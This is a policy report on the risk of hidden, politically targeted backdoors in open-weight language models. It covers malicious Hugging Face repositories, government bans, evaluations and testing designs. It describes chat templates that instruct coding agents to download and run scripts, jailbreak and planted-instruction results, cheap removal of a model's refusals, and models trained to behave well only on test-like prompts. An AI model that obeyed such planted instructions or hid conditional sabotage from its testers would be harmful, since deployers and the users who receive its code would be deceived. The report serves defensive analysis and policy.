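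The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and appeared to be automatically generated. A popular page is therefore weak evidence that its owner has a reputation to lose. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer found a possible link to an earlier npm campaign but did not identify who was responsible.

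A scan of the whole site in November 2026 found five more malicious repositories among 3.27 million. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two contained a Windows trojan and three had chat templates with instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times. In every case the malicious part was in the file or the template, where a conventional search could find it, so the count doesn't show how many models have learned to behave harmfully under certain conditions.

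### Removing a model

Two clauses in Hugging Face's rules might cover a politically targeted model, though neither mentions hidden conditions. One, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". A model that generates instructions for an agent to steal credentials would break this rule, but a program with a missing login check is not obviously malicious code. The other clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, covers content that harms individuals or groups. According to ConductAtlas, the site can remove or disable content and suspend or terminate accounts.

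Hugging Face can act quickly when the evidence is clear. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attacker who uploaded a fake model containing a credential stealer, then returned under a new name five hours later with another. The second model drew no warning, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day. This limited the damage, but the threat of losing an account does little to deter someone who can easily return under a new name.

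Sites enforce rules less consistently when the rules require judgment. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In an earlier, openly political case, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden. If a site removed a Chinese model for treating Americans worse but kept an American model with a similar gap in treatment, people who release models would reasonably see the removal as political.

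A site could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what evidence each response requires. If two independent testers reproduced a blatant payload, the site could disable the model immediately. For an unexplained gap in code security, it could put a notice on the model's page with links to the test and the releaser's reply. GitHub's rules on malware and exploits are a partial precedent. GitHub contacts project owners about restrictions where possible, keeps them temporary where feasible, and allows appeals.

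Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model's repository opens a public discussion, so other deployers can see the complaint and try to reproduce it. The releaser can see it too, so a tester should save the model's files before filing the report.

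## What can governments require, and at what cost?

Governments can ban models from particular developers or countries, make companies disclose which models their products contain, or set tests that models must pass. The United States has mostly barred its own agencies from using certain models, while the European Union has mostly required documentation. Neither appears to require anyone to check whether a general-purpose model treats users differently by nationality.

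### The House committees' report

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees said Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can serve millions of customers from one saved copy or add thousands of downloads by fetching the model every time a server starts.

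In the case studies, Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another that summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not reveal this use. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, but doing so has no effect on politically targeted behavior hidden in the weights.

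The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warn that Chinese models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matches what CrowdStrike reported about DeepSeek-R1, but CrowdStrike's gap was small and an attempt to replicate it failed, so it is weak support for a ban. Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder is stronger evidence, but it concerns code, while Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support.

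The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley lists a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an American open-weight initiative. The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban.

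Such a ban depends on disclosure, because a contractor could have used Cursor's Composer 2 in good faith before its Chinese base model became known. A bill of materials would help if sellers filled it in honestly.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. Models are easier to replace in one respect, because the work doesn't involve removing equipment from cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Models are harder to find than network equipment, as the chairmen acknowledge, because a company can rename a model and build it into another product.

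A ban could also leave companies with worse or more expensive models. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### The DeepSeek order

The US government already bans products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order dated July 24, 2026 and published on October 20. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". They had 60 days to request an exception, which required a compelling reason such as the effect on a critical mission. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not apply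 to private companies or individuals.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's service. Its servers are in China, where the government has broad legal authority to access private companies' systems, and its app collects personal data. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own machines would avoid these problems. Only one stated risk clearly applies to such a copy, namely that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The interim precautions also focus on data transfer, with DHS encouraging agencies to monitor traffic and control data leaving their networks until they have removed DeepSeek. These steps could expose a model that sends files abroad, but not one that leaves a login check out of a program it writes.

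The order also draws awkward boundaries. An agency would have to remove a tool built on DeepSeek but could keep one built on Kimi, although both come from Chinese companies subject to the same laws. It is less clear how to treat a model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's answers without using its weights. A rule that traced only the weights could miss biases like those CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model.

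Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, wants a wider ban. He says in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that his No Adversarial AI Act would keep all AI models from foreign adversaries out of federal systems. Congress had not passed the bill when he said this in October.

### The September bill

Another, softer bill, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, passed a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on September 1, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

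Publicity could help deployers if it included test results they could reproduce. Airbnb could not learn from a general warning about Chinese models whether its version of Qwen gives worse answers to guests in Taipei, and the warning would give a company using an American model no reason to check that model.

The bill was still far from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

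### What the government's evaluators measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main tester of AI models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to give CAISI a basis in law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had already told CAISI to assess foreign adversaries' models, including for possible backdoors.

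CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, measured the models' abilities, security and political answers. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models.

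These results cover only how the model responds to attacks and to questions about politics. Nobody compared the code it writes for an American agency with the code it writes for others, so a model that resists every jailbreak could still sabotage one group of users.

CAISI came closer to testing for conditional behavior when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025. It asked political questions in several languages and found much heavier censorship in Chinese than in English. That comparison tests language as a possible trigger, but only for censorship. The same design would work for security flaws if CAISI replaced the political questions with coding tasks.

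In the more recent official finding cited in the House report, NIST called the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. According to the report, someone could reduce the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400. This serious risk comes from people who misuse the model, and a ban on using it in federal offices would not stop them.

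### What the EU AI Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, a company that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, with its weights and architecture public, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. It still has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but a summary of the main sources would almost certainly not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

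The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. DeepSeek-R1 probably falls below this line. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. For R1's base model, that gives

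6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to hidden conditions, which researchers have planted in models thousands of times cheaper to train.

Third parties who modify models mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor would qualify if, as its vice president said, Kimi accounted for only a quarter of the total computing for Composer 2, because Cursor would then have used three times as much as went into Kimi. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, which cost less than $50, would fall far short of the threshold.

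Article 15 of the Act comes closest to covering a planted condition. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pretrained components. A system that decides who qualifies for public benefits is high-risk, but the Estonian city's help desk, which only answers questions about benefits, probably isn't. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027. Article 15 doesn't specify a test, so a provider could scan for fixed phrases and never compare users of different nationalities.

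### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

The Act largely exempts volunteers. Someone who maintains free software without making a business of it is not a manufacturer. A foundation or company that supports open-source software over the long term can be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and cannot be fined. Miller would probably have been neither a manufacturer nor a steward, since a steward has to be an organization. A company such as Unity, whose product included his package, would have had to check the components it used.

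This puts the burden on someone a regulator can find, which is sensible when the author of a component may be anonymous or abroad. But the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights sold alone might not count. A coding tool with a model built in is easier to classify, and its manufacturer would have to take care in choosing the model.

Even then, the Act fits some hidden behaviors better than others. A trigger phrase that lets an attacker steal credentials looks like an exploitable vulnerability, but a tendency to write slightly weaker code for Belarusian customers may not count as one, because the flaws are in the customers' programs and no attacker has to do anything to the tool. The duty to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities also applies only to vulnerabilities that somebody has found.

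### Rules about the developer's country

The main argument for country-based rules is that governments can compel developers. A government that can order a developer to plant a hidden condition can probably also order it to keep quiet, and foreign courts may have no way to punish anyone. Since no available test can rule out a hidden condition, an agency has reason to consider who could have planted one.

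Who developed a model still matters after it passes testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer's model has a 2% chance of containing a planted condition, another's has a 0.1% chance, and tests miss 60% of such conditions. If both models pass, the chances fall to about 1.2% and 0.06%, but the first model is still about 20 times as likely to be compromised.

Country-based rules are also cheap to apply when the origin is known. A procurement officer can exclude DeepSeek without running 1,000 prompts.

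The main weakness of bans based on a model's country of origin is that the country often doesn't indicate who last changed the weights. An American fine-tuner or an employee with a grievance could add politically targeted behavior to an American model. The unauthorized change to Grok happened at an American company. A model can also evade a ban under a new name, and a ban gives sellers a reason to hide where their models came from.

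A country-based ban would also treat very different models alike. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was far more willing than DeepSeek V4 Flash to write posts critical of China, but the ban would exclude both. Chinese developers would therefore get no reward for removing political behavior.

### Rules about tested behavior

A behavior-based rule would apply to every model, whatever its name or origin. It could set a maximum gap between groups of users on tasks that matter, such as writing secure code. To pass, a developer would have to show that the gap is below the limit, which takes more responses than failing to find a gap. The approximate number for each version of the prompt is

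n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Suppose the normal rate of harmful output, p, is 20% and the largest gap allowed, m, is 5 percentage points. With about 2,000 independent responses per version, an unbiased model would have a 99% chance of passing on one cue, while a model with a gap of exactly 5 points would have only a 5% chance. Testing ten cues against a shared control would take about 22,000 responses, and an unbiased model would have at least a 90% chance of passing on all ten. A large developer could easily afford this test.

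However, many honest developers would fail. Chang and colleagues found an average gap of 5.4 points between Traditional Chinese and English prompts, which is over the limit even though nobody planted it. Regulators should treat a failed test as a defect to fix or disclose, not as proof of sabotage.

A model with a planted condition could also pass if its developer knows the ten cues and chooses an eleventh, or trains the model to behave well on prompts that look like tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. US law already banned such "defeat devices", so regulators could punish the concealment as well as the pollution. An AI law could ban undisclosed conditions that harm particular users. Testers could keep some of their cues secret and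 sample real use.

The two kinds of rule fail in different cases:

| Case | Country-based rule | Behavior-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model with a planted condition nobody has thought to test | Blocks it | Passes it |
| Composer 2 before anyone knew its origin | Allows it | Tests it like any other model |
| American model altered by an insider | Allows it | Catches it only if the tests include the cue |
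| Chinese model with no harmful gap | Blocks it | Passes it |
| American model with a large accidental gap | Allows it | Fails it |

### What a ban on open models would cost

Supporters of open-weight models have a good argument against restricting them all. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate an attack. Investigators can benefit from running a model on their own machines, because the logs may contain passwords and customer data that should not go to another company. The supplier of a downloaded model also can't withdraw or change it during an investigation. A hidden condition would still be a risk, but investigators can check the model's conclusions against the logs.

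Open weights also let outsiders study models' political behavior, as CrowdStrike and Haselhorst et al. did. If a ban led developers to offer their models only as hosted services, deployers could no longer run any test that needs the weights.

A government cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For hidden conditions, the best chokepoints are probably government purchasing, the companies that sell finished products, and the sites that host models.

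Any restriction would be less burdensome if deployers had better alternatives. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. More choice would help deployers, though an American model would need the same tests as a Chinese one.

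A country-based ban is easiest to justify for systems where one missed condition could be disastrous, such as weapons or power grid controls. For most other uses, a ban excludes useful models and can be evaded by renaming a banned one. Governments would do better to require all sellers, wherever the developer is based, to name the base model, supply checksums and allow independent matched-prompt tests. An agency could write these terms into its next contract for a coding assistant without waiting for Congress.
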